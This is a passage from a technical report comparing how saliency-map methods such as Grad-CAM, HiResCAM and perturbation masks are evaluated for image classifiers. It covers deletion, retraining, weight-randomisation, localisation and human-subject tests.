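Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this suspicion with two "maps" that contain no information about any network. One marks random pixels for removal, and the other marks a random rectangle of the same area. When half of each bird photograph was removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71.0% with random pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle. Accuracy was lower with the rectangle because a network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing head.

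Song and colleagues then slightly blurred the maps of several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Only Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, which the team attributes to its low resolution, since a map that is already smooth changes little when blurred.

The blurring result is slightly less damaging than it sounds, because some of the blurred maps may really have been better. Removing noise from a measurement also adds no information, but it can make the measurement more accurate. The random rectangle result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a connected shape is enough to cause a large fall in accuracy, and Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations both produce connected shapes.

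The same problem affects random deletion, which applied studies use as a control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order over 200 images. The insertion areas are 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for the random order. The paper treats this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. If the random order scattered its pixels, part of the gap may come from Grad-CAM removing a connected region. Deleting random blobs, or a disc at the centre of the image, would be a stricter control.

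Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises trains only by their tracks, and a faithful map marks the tracks. If the tracks are removed from every training image, a new network can learn to recognise the trains themselves. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map scores poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until all copies of redundant information are removed. They argue that a clear fall is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. That seems right, but the original network may not have used those pixels.

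### Replacements that are harder to detect

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to identify the class from that shape. To measure this, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

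To make the hole hard to see, they fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where the neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel gives one equation, and they solve all the equations together. They then add a little random noise to hide the regular pattern.

The new filling made the test much more consistent. A good test should rank methods similarly whether the tester removes the most important or the least important pixels first. When a constant colour filled the removed pixels, the two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.01, meaning no agreement. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the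 retraining, which cut computing time by about 99%, and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

Consistent results can still be inaccurate, though, since two versions of a test can share a bias. Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, and slight blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons, two more than under ROAR. Rong and colleagues' eight methods were all variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so their results are not direct evidence about Grad-CAM or masks. A mask made by deletion also keeps its advantage under ROAD, which still deletes pixels and checks the network's output. ROAD fills in the deleted pixels from their surroundings, which resembles the blur used in the mask search.

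### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps changed. This test doesn't require deleting any part of the image. If a map stays the same after the weights are replaced, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Testers usually randomize the network's weights layer by layer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists ways to compare the maps, including rank correlation and a measure of visual similarity. A second version of the test instead trains another network on shuffled labels. That network cannot have learned what distinguishes the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained one.

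Grad-CAM and the plain pixel gradient pass this check, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the two that fail as essentially edge detectors. Guided Grad-CAM inherits the fault from guided backpropagation, yet it had the highest correlation with occlusion in Selvaraju and colleagues' test, so a method can rank first in one test of faithfulness and fail another.

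Fong and colleagues applied the test to extremal perturbations by randomising VGG16's layers from last to first. They used a version of the method that rewards a high score inside the mask and a low score outside it. The masks clearly changed. They show this in pictures rather than with a similarity score.

Passing this test is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient. A method that always marked the least important part of the image would pass, because that part also changes with the weights. Grad-CAM passes even though it can highlight a strip of the image that the network cannot use.

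Methods can also pass the randomisation test to different degrees. After Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised a network, its Grad-CAM++ maps still had a rank correlation of 0.683 with the original maps. Grad-CAM++ never gives a feature map a negative weight, so its result probably stays close to a plain sum of the feature maps, and even random filters respond to the outlines in a picture.

This also makes failure harder to interpret. If a picture shows a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and similar maps could then be correct for both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoided this problem by using images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps then had to change with the task, and guided backpropagation passed. The paper concludes that the original test's result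 depends on the data. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it does not explain why the method's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look almost the same.

Fong and Vedaldi made a related check without changing the weights. They altered images slightly so that the network gave a wrong answer, and computed masks for its top answer before and after. Using only the mask, a second classifier correctly identified whether an image had been altered in 93.6% of cases, far more often than with other kinds of heatmaps. Applying the mask to the altered image also restored the network's original answer 40.64% of the time. The masks therefore change when the same network reaches a different answer for different reasons. They may work especially well here because the alterations and the mask search both exploit the network's sensitivity to small changes.

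### One MRI classifier, several verdicts

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much a deletion result can depend on the tester's choices. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and compared several kinds of saliency map on 116 test scans. They deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a fixed black value, a fixed white value (both outside the scans' normal range), or the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the patches out of the transformer's computation. Gradient Attention Rollout, one of the methods in the table, combines gradients with the transformer's record of how strongly its patches influence each other. Lower values in the table are better.

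| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM is hardly better than a random order with black patches, but far better with attention masking. The maps are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the replacement. Black patches seem to disturb the network so much that their position hardly matters. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, but it cannot be used with convolutional networks.

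The leading method also changes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie over the whole deletion curve. Over the first 30% of deletions, Gradient Attention Rollout leads with a score of 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better). Grad-CAM leads at insertion, 0.637 to 0.621 (higher is better). These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

The choice of class had a larger effect. Some methods for transformers produce the same map for an image whatever the class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes to make them comparable. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order, while HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Grad-CAM therefore scores clearly better than HiResCAM when each map explains one class, but worse when the maps are averaged.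 A comparison that mixed the two kinds of map would partly measure which methods were given the class.

HiResCAM's poor result for single classes does not contradict its guarantee, because the guarantee does not cover transformers. Grad-CAM's lead may reflect greater faithfulness, since averaging can steady noisy gradients. It may also come from the more diffuse maps that Poolpol and colleagues noticed, if the deletion test favours connected regions here too.

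Poolpol and colleagues say that the size of the deleted patches also affects such tests, but they did not vary it. Their classifier was right for only 57% of the scans, and they did not test optimised masks. A fair comparison of masks with Grad-CAM would have to replace the deleted regions with something the mask search had not used, and include a control that deletes connected random regions of the same size.

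## Why can a map find the object and still misdescribe the network?

Localisation tests compare a map with the region people marked as the object, but the network may have used a different region. Many networks use the surroundings as well as the object, such as the tracks under a train, or rely mainly on one part of the object, such as an animal's head. In these cases, a map that matches the annotation must misdescribe the network, and a perfectly faithful map scores badly on localisation. Faithfulness tests compare the map with what the network used, so they agree reliably with localisation tests only if the network uses the whole object and nothing else.

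A property of IoU, the overlap measure from the box test, limits how right such a map can be. Let $A$ be the annotated object, $R$ the region the network relied on and $M$ the region the map marks. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so going from one region to another directly is never longer than going through a third. It follows that

$$\mathrm{IoU}(M,R)\le 1-\big|\mathrm{IoU}(M,A)-\mathrm{IoU}(R,A)\big|$$

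In the made-up animal example, the network relies mainly on the head, which has an IoU of 0.2 with the whole animal. A map with an IoU of 0.9 with the animal can therefore have an IoU of at most 0.3 with the head.

Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU with annotated objects to judge whether an explanation is correct. They add that people cannot instead outline by hand the regions a network used, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do that would not need an explanation method. In their view, only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful. That seems too strict, since blurring a region and running the network again also provides evidence, though only about one picture and one kind of edit.

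### A spoon, a plant and a pair of lungs

A map can pass both tests, fail both, or pass only one.

| | Agrees with what the network used | Disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Marks the object** | HiResCAM, in a photograph where Grad-CAM missed the object | Grad-CAM, in the photograph of a potted plant |
| **Misses the object** | The mask over the spoon, for "chocolate sauce" | Grad-CAM, in the chest scans |

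A map that highlights the spoon is the clearest case of a faithful map that would fail a localisation test. Anyone asked to draw a box around the chocolate sauce would probably choose the jar. But when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around each object in turn, blurring the spoon lowered the probability of chocolate sauce more. A map of the jar might not be entirely wrong, but it would leave out the more important evidence. The comparison is fair only if the two boxes remove similar amounts of the picture. Because the deletion game can pick out such misleading associations, Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to compete on localisation.

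The errors are reversed for the potted plant. The Grad-CAM map covered the plant, which would have satisfied an annotator, but it didn't show that the network used other parts of the picture. Anyone checking whether the network relied on the wrong cues would have missed this.

In the chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart for an abnormality of the lungs. Both this map and the mask over the spoon would fail a localisation test, even though the network does rely on the spoon and probably doesn't rely on the heart.

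### Eyes and feet

Reliance on one part of the object is common enough to show up in averages over many images. Fong and Vedaldi's masks covered only the face of a Pekinese dog and only the upper half of a truck. To see whether this was a pattern, they used 3,558 ImageNet photographs of animals from 76 classes, in which people had marked the eyes and feet. They averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each marked point. In all 76 classes, the masks deleted the eyes more strongly than the feet.

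The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. Part of the difference between feet and eyes may come from the search, which starts from a disc at the centre of the image. If eyes tend to be closer to the centre than feet, the masks would highlight the eyes even if the network did not rely on them more. Comparing the eyes with other points at the same distance from the centre would show whether this happened.

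Grad-CAM can highlight a whole object even when the network relied on only one part of it. Suppose a dog fills four cells of the grid, and one feature map is equally active in all four and zero elsewhere. The final linear layer gives the head cell a weight of 1 and every other cell a weight of 0.

| Method | Cells marked | IoU with the dog | Cells that affect the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Head only | 0.25 | Head only |
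| Grad-CAM | All four | 1 | Head only |

Grad-CAM averages the weights over the grid and applies the average to the whole feature map, so all four cells become equally bright. The resulting map fits the dog perfectly, so the averaging error improves the localisation score, even though setting three of the four cells to zero would leave the logit unchanged.

### Better overlap from the less exact map

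Draelos and Carin measured this effect on 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs, in which people had outlined 2,148 objects from 20 classes. They used their variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet, for which HiResCAM's maps are exact. They chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network, so that a poor threshold wouldn't lower either method's score.

| Network | Grad-CAM, mean IoU | HiResCAM, mean IoU |
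|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Grad-CAM, the less exact method, located objects slightly better than HiResCAM on both networks, though not in every class. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM led by 8 points for sofas, but HiResCAM led in five classes and tied in two. On the DenseNet variant, HiResCAM led in nine of the 20 classes. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging gives too much weight to the strongest feature maps. In one photograph they worked through step by step, those maps happened to cover more of the object.

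People also preferred Grad-CAM's maps, although they were less exact. The 42 online workers who compared the sizes of 250 pairs of maps also judged which map in each pair was rounder and which was more focused on the named object, giving 3,750 answers in all. They picked Grad-CAM's map more often as the rounder one in all 20 classes and as the more focused one in 18.

These impressions did not always match the measured overlap. For trains, workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused 62% of the time and HiResCAM 16%, although HiResCAM's maps overlapped the trains slightly better (43.0% compared with 41.5%). The workers saw only a sample of the photographs, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, a map that looks focused may not be the most faithful one or the one that best fits the object.

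Draelos and Carin propose that if a method is known to be faithful, its IoU can be used to evaluate the network instead of the method. They take HiResCAM's low scores as a sign that both networks used the background to some extent. This doesn't quite follow, because a network that used only the animals' heads would also get a low IoU. The share of the map that falls outside the object would separate these two cases.

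### When the network does use the object

If we know that the network uses the object, localisation is fair evidence in the limiting case where $R$ and $A$ are the same region. A map's overlap with the object is then also its overlap with what the network used.

The trouble is how close to this limit a comparison has to be. Suppose one map's IoU with the object is higher than another's by a gap $g$. The distance property guarantees that the first map is also closer to the network's region only if

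$$\mathrm{IoU}(R,A)>1-\frac{g}{2}$$

Grad-CAM's lead on the ResNet variant was 0.027. A lead that small guarantees the same ranking against the region the network used only if that region and the object have an IoU above 0.98. HiResCAM's maps, which are exact for that network, had an average IoU of only 0.291 with the objects. The rankings may still agree below the 0.98 limit, but this isn't guaranteed. Knowing that a network uses the object in a loose sense is therefore not enough to interpret a lead of two or three points.

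Location is much better evidence when the experimenter controls which regions the network can use. In the VGG with a blocked strip and in the grids of four photographs, certain regions could not affect the score, so any brightness there was an error. These tests can show that a map is wrong if it highlights those regions, but they can't show which of two maps is more accurate if neither does.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, the sign-language study that compared Grad-CAM with a random order, gives an example of such a choice. A small convolutional network identifies 38 hand signs, so the hand is the relevant object. In the eight example images, both the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps peaked on the hand, even in front of brightly coloured lockers and a whiteboard full of writing. The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM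 maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it.

The paper tested the maps on 200 images. For the "average drop", it multiplied each image by its map, leaving only the highlighted area visible, and measured how much the network's confidence fell.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% |
| Images in which confidence rose (higher is better) | 7.50% | 0.50% |
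| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 |

The tighter maps were less faithful on every measure. According to the paper, this is because the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so a map of the fingers alone leaves out context the network needs.

The average drop exaggerates the difference, because it favours broad maps. A map that was fully bright everywhere would leave the image untouched and score a perfect drop of zero. Insertion also tends to reward broad maps, so the deletion result is the most convincing. Tightness was judged by eye and not against an annotation, so the paper does not show that Grad-CAM++ would have won a localisation test. Its results still show that two maps can both peak on the right object and differ in how well they describe the network.

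A map can also highlight the right object without showing what the network uses there. In the main experiment, the same signers appeared in the training and test images, and the network reached 96.37% accuracy. When the researchers retrained it and tested it on six people it had never seen, accuracy fell to 85.18%. They attribute the gap to cues such as the shape of a familiar person's hand. A heatmap that highlights the hand doesn't show whether the network recognises the sign or partly recognises whose hand it is.

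In the study's failure cases, the maps also located the hand correctly but could not show why the network was wrong. In five misclassified images, the map for the correct sign and the map for the wrong one both fell on the same hand. The most common confusion was between two signs that differ in details too fine for a 14 by 14 grid to show.

### What smoothing removes

Smoothing a map can also help it match the object while making it less faithful to the network. Most objects are connected shapes, so a smooth blob fits them better than scattered specks, even if the specks are closer to how the network responds. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues try to measure how much faithfulness a method loses by smoothing in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025).

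They start from the grainy look of pixel-gradient maps. They argue that the grain is not just noise, because networks built with ReLUs have sharp transitions and can depend on very fine detail. A method that produces a smooth map in effect explains a smoother stand-in for the network, called a surrogate. If $f$ is the network and $\tilde f$ the surrogate, the "explanation gap" adds up the squared difference between their gradients over the data:

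$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert_2^2\,dx$$

Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the gap is hard to compute directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead compare how much fine detail the maps contain. They split each map into patterns of different spatial frequency, as one might split a sound into low and high notes, and compute the average frequency:

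$$\mathrm{EF}(e)=\int\omega\,S_e(\omega)\,d\omega,\qquad \Delta\mathrm{EF}=\big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f)-\mathrm{EF}(e)\big|$$

Here $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of map $e$ at frequency $\omega$. Fine-grained maps have a higher average frequency than maps made of broad blobs. $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$, the difference between a map's average frequency and the plain gradient's, is a proxy for the gap. The table lists $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

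| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM has the largest gap on the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, and on the small network its gap is close to SmoothGrad's. This is consistent with Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which cannot show fine detail.

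But "faithful" here means that a map's gap from the pixel gradient is small, so the gradient itself gets a perfect zero by definition. As the two-pixel example showed, the gradient can still mark the wrong pixel as more important. The frequency measure also ignores position. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a map moved from the dog to the sofa would get the same score.

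The ResNet-50 result shows that a map can be exact by one meaning of faithfulness and do poorly by another. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM before the ReLU gives each cell's exact share of the logit, up to a constant factor, yet it has the largest gap in the table. This is possible because the map describes coarse cells and contains nothing about the fine pixel patterns that made them active. The gap is best read as a measure of lost detail, not as evidence that Grad-CAM marks the wrong region.

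Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried smoothing the network instead of the explanation. They replaced each ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version and retrained the small network. The plain gradient's average frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202, still with no gap, and Grad-CAM's gap shrank from 0.097 to 0.025. When they trained such networks for longer, the smoother ones were less accurate. This approach may suit someone still choosing a network, but it cannot explain one already in use.

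The size and smoothness of a map do not reliably indicate how faithful it is. HiResCAM's exact maps were usually smaller than Grad-CAM's, but in the sign-language study the broader maps did better.

### Does the conflict depend on the network?

The same method can do well on one network and badly on another. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images, and scored only images the network classified correctly. They grouped their measures into faithfulness, localisation and robustness, which they measured by how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

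The table gives Grad-CAM's scores on ImageNet, with its rank among the 11 methods in brackets.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.630 (1st) | 0.525 (1st) | 0.384 (2nd) |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.165 (11th) | 0.138 (4th) | 0.248 (11th) |
| "Localisation" (higher is better) | 0.724 (1st) | 0.708 (1st) | 0.595 (1st) |
| Change in the map (lower is better) | 0.575 (10th) | 0.400 (8th) | 0.299 (4th) |

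Grad-CAM ranks first or second at insertion on all three networks but last at deletion on two of them. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that its coarse maps restore the network's confidence quickly but include a lot of irrelevant area.

The benchmark's "localisation" measures restore the highlighted regions of a blurred image and record how the network responds, much as insertion does. They use no human annotation, so the benchmark does not test the conflict with it. In this report's terms, the measures test faithfulness, so the different rankings show that faithfulness tests can give different results.

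There are also reasons to be cautious about the overall rankings. The two localisation measures should differ, since one tracks confidence and the other tracks whether the answer is correct, but their published results are identical in every row. Counting both therefore gives one result double weight. On nine of the ten medical collections, Grad-CAM's localisation score on the ResNet-50 was exactly 0.500 with no spread, so it carried little information about the maps. Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in one table and 4.50 in another.

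Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to how they were trained, because both use the same type of transformer. But the supplementary material lists patches of 16 pixels for ViT-Base and 32 for CLIP, so patch size may explain some of the differences.

A study of lung scans shows how easily researchers can confuse the two ideas when they compare networks by eye. For *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) trained four convolutional networks and a vision transformer to sort 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients into normal, benign and malignant. The transformer reached 89% accuracy, and the convolutional networks reached 83–88%.

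Panboonyuen defines separate measures for localisation, faithfulness and consistency but reports no values for them. The localisation measure is the share of the tumour that the map covers, so a map that covered the whole scan would get a perfect score. The only evidence about the maps is ten example slices. The abstract states that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the transformer, while the results describe the transformer's maps as the most precise. A map can be both precise and unfaithful, but ten slices without a deletion test cannot establish either claim.

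The DenseNet's maps in this study often had bright areas at the edge of the scan. Panboonyuen suspects that the network had learned a shortcut, such as a pattern in the border of the image. If so, the maps correctly showed a flaw in the network. This explanation is plausible because DenseNets end in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer reflects what each cell added to the logit. But a cell at the edge can also depend on distant pixels, so confirming the shortcut would require covering the border and running the network again.

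Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, changed only the training of a vision transformer. They trained one copy to name 200 species of bird and another to write captions for the same photographs. They then trained both to name the birds, and the two reached similar accuracy (85.7% and 84.7%). They drew the maps by combining the transformer's attention weights with gradients, much as Gradient Attention Rollout does.

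| Measure | Trained on labels | Trained on captions first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map on the background | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Average confidence, most important patches removed first | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Average confidence, least important patches removed first | 0.772 | 0.705 |

The caption-trained network's maps concentrated more on the bird, although the method had not changed. A localisation score therefore partly measures the network, and we learn little about the method by comparing scores from different networks.

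Kibria and Lafond read the lower figure in the second row as a sign of better faithfulness, since removing the highlighted patches did more damage. But removing the least important patches also did more damage, so the caption-trained network may just be less tolerant of missing patches. A faithful map should make the results of the two removal orders differ as much as possible. The difference shrank slightly, from 0.595 to 0.572, so faithfulness probably did not improve, even though localisation clearly did.

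## Do the maps help people judge a classifier?

The maps help with some judgements, but there is little evidence that they help people notice when a prediction is wrong. A person might use a map to confirm a suspected flaw, to discover an unsuspected one, or to decide whether to accept a single prediction. A map that helps with one task can be useless for another. The papers that introduced Grad-CAM and the masks tested only a small part of these uses.

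### The first studies with people

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 43 workers looked at saliency maps for photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and said which kind the map showed. The researchers made 90 maps with each of four methods and collected nine answers for every map. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to the Grad-CAM region, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which supplies that detail.

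In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, without knowing which network was which. They rated the two networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network.

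But the workers showed most of this preference even without Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation still gives convincing pictures when a network's weights are random, so the workers may have preferred VGG-16 partly because its design produces cleaner pictures. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it cannot rule this out.

Neither study used plain Grad-CAM maps, so we don't know whether people would have done as well without the sharper detail. The researchers didn't ask anyone to find an error in either study, and in the second they used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

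Fong and Vedaldi did not test their masks on people. In their closest experiment, a second classifier recognised slightly altered images from the masks. They trained this classifier, an AlexNet, on 4,000 heatmaps and tested it on 1,000. They describe the masks for altered images as visibly abnormal, but a person would first have to know what a normal mask looks like, and nobody measured how well people can tell normal masks from abnormal ones.

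### Confirming a suspected flaw

The best evidence that Grad-CAM helps people judge a classifier comes from one that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. They retrained a VGG-16 on the top 250 results for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

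The cause was a gender imbalance in the training images. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%.

This rise supports the diagnosis, but the maps' contribution is less clear. Counting the errors by gender would have exposed the same pattern, and no comparison group looked for the fault without maps. The new images may also have helped for other reasons, such as greater variety. The people who read the maps had invented the method, so other users might not have reached the same diagnosis.

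For masks, the nearest equivalent is the comparison of eyes and feet. Fong and Vedaldi noticed the pattern while looking through their masks, then measured it. This is a sensible way to use the maps, because a few striking pictures can easily mislead. But they checked the pattern using more masks from the same method. To confirm that the network itself relied more on eyes, they would have had to blur the eyes and the feet separately and compare the drops in the score.

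Work on other kinds of map shows the need for such a check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built flaws into networks by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. They counted a network as flawed if adding this cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if each cue did so less than 10% of the time.

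They then compared four kinds of gradient-based map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and two random images usually score well below 0.1. For hand X-rays that contained the tag, the flawed network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they did mark the tag. But the sound network's maps for the same X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although that network did not rely on the tag. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a flaw until someone removes the tag and reruns the network. With the blurred background, the maps did not reliably reveal the flaw even to someone who knew what to look for.

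Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
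|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as the tag. Participants rejected the flawed network only with TCAV, and only after a warning. The SmoothGrad maps lowered the flawed network's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became less sure of the network but did not reject it.

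The user study included neither Grad-CAM nor masks, so it doesn't show how well either would help people judge a classifier. Grad-CAM could cause similar false alarms in networks such as VGG, where it can highlight regions the network did not use.

### Discovering a flaw that nobody suspected

The strongest evidence for Grad-CAM comes from a study in which people had to work out a network's rule for themselves. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, treat an explanation as useful if it helps people predict what the network will answer for new images. They measure this as a ratio:

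$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who saw } K \text{ examples with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who saw } K \text{ examples without maps}}$$

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the network, whether or not the network is right. Each participant studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. The maps appeared only during the study phase. A map shown during the test could reveal the answer without teaching anyone the rule. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas but did not depend on the network.

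Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and used three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

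| Maps during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Pixel gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

In the test with huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, more than any other method. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so people could not do well just by recognising the animals. They had to learn that the network was using the background. Grad-CAM probably did much better than the grainy pixel gradient because a broad, soft patch over the snow is easy to read.

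For the leaves, the ranking of the methods nearly reversed. The pixel gradient and SmoothGrad clearly helped, whereas Grad-CAM's gain of seven points was not statistically significant. The useful cues were details such as veins and leaf edges, which a coarse map cannot separate. For the foxes, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a map shows only where to look. If the network uses the ears of both foxes, a bright patch on the ears does not show whether their shape, size or colour decides the answer.

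The flaw in the husky test was still easy to discover, because the background was visible in every picture and affected so many answers that people had good reason to look for an odd rule. A hospital tag that appears in one X-ray out of a thousand is much harder to find, because a map can mark the tag only in an image that contains it. In the study of built-in flaws, people who had not been warned never conclusively rejected the flawed network, whichever explanation they saw.

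*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation expose misleading cues that nobody has named in advance, and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective. But a person may not notice a signal that a statistical test can find in a set of maps.

There is much less evidence that masks help with this task. The spoon in the chocolate-sauce picture was a real discovery, but it is a single example that Fong and Vedaldi chose to show. Occlusion, the simplest related method, did help people with the huskies and wolves. Masks may plausibly help too, but Colin and colleagues did not test them.

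### Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

Selvaraju and colleagues made Guided Grad-CAM pictures for photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". This can help a developer understand a mistake, but a reasonable-looking map for a wrong answer can mislead someone who has to decide whether the answer is right.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this problem for plain Grad-CAM maps, with 50 participants in each study. Each participant saw a photograph and the map for the network's answer, but not the name of the class, and rated how confident they were that the answer was correct. On photographs of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

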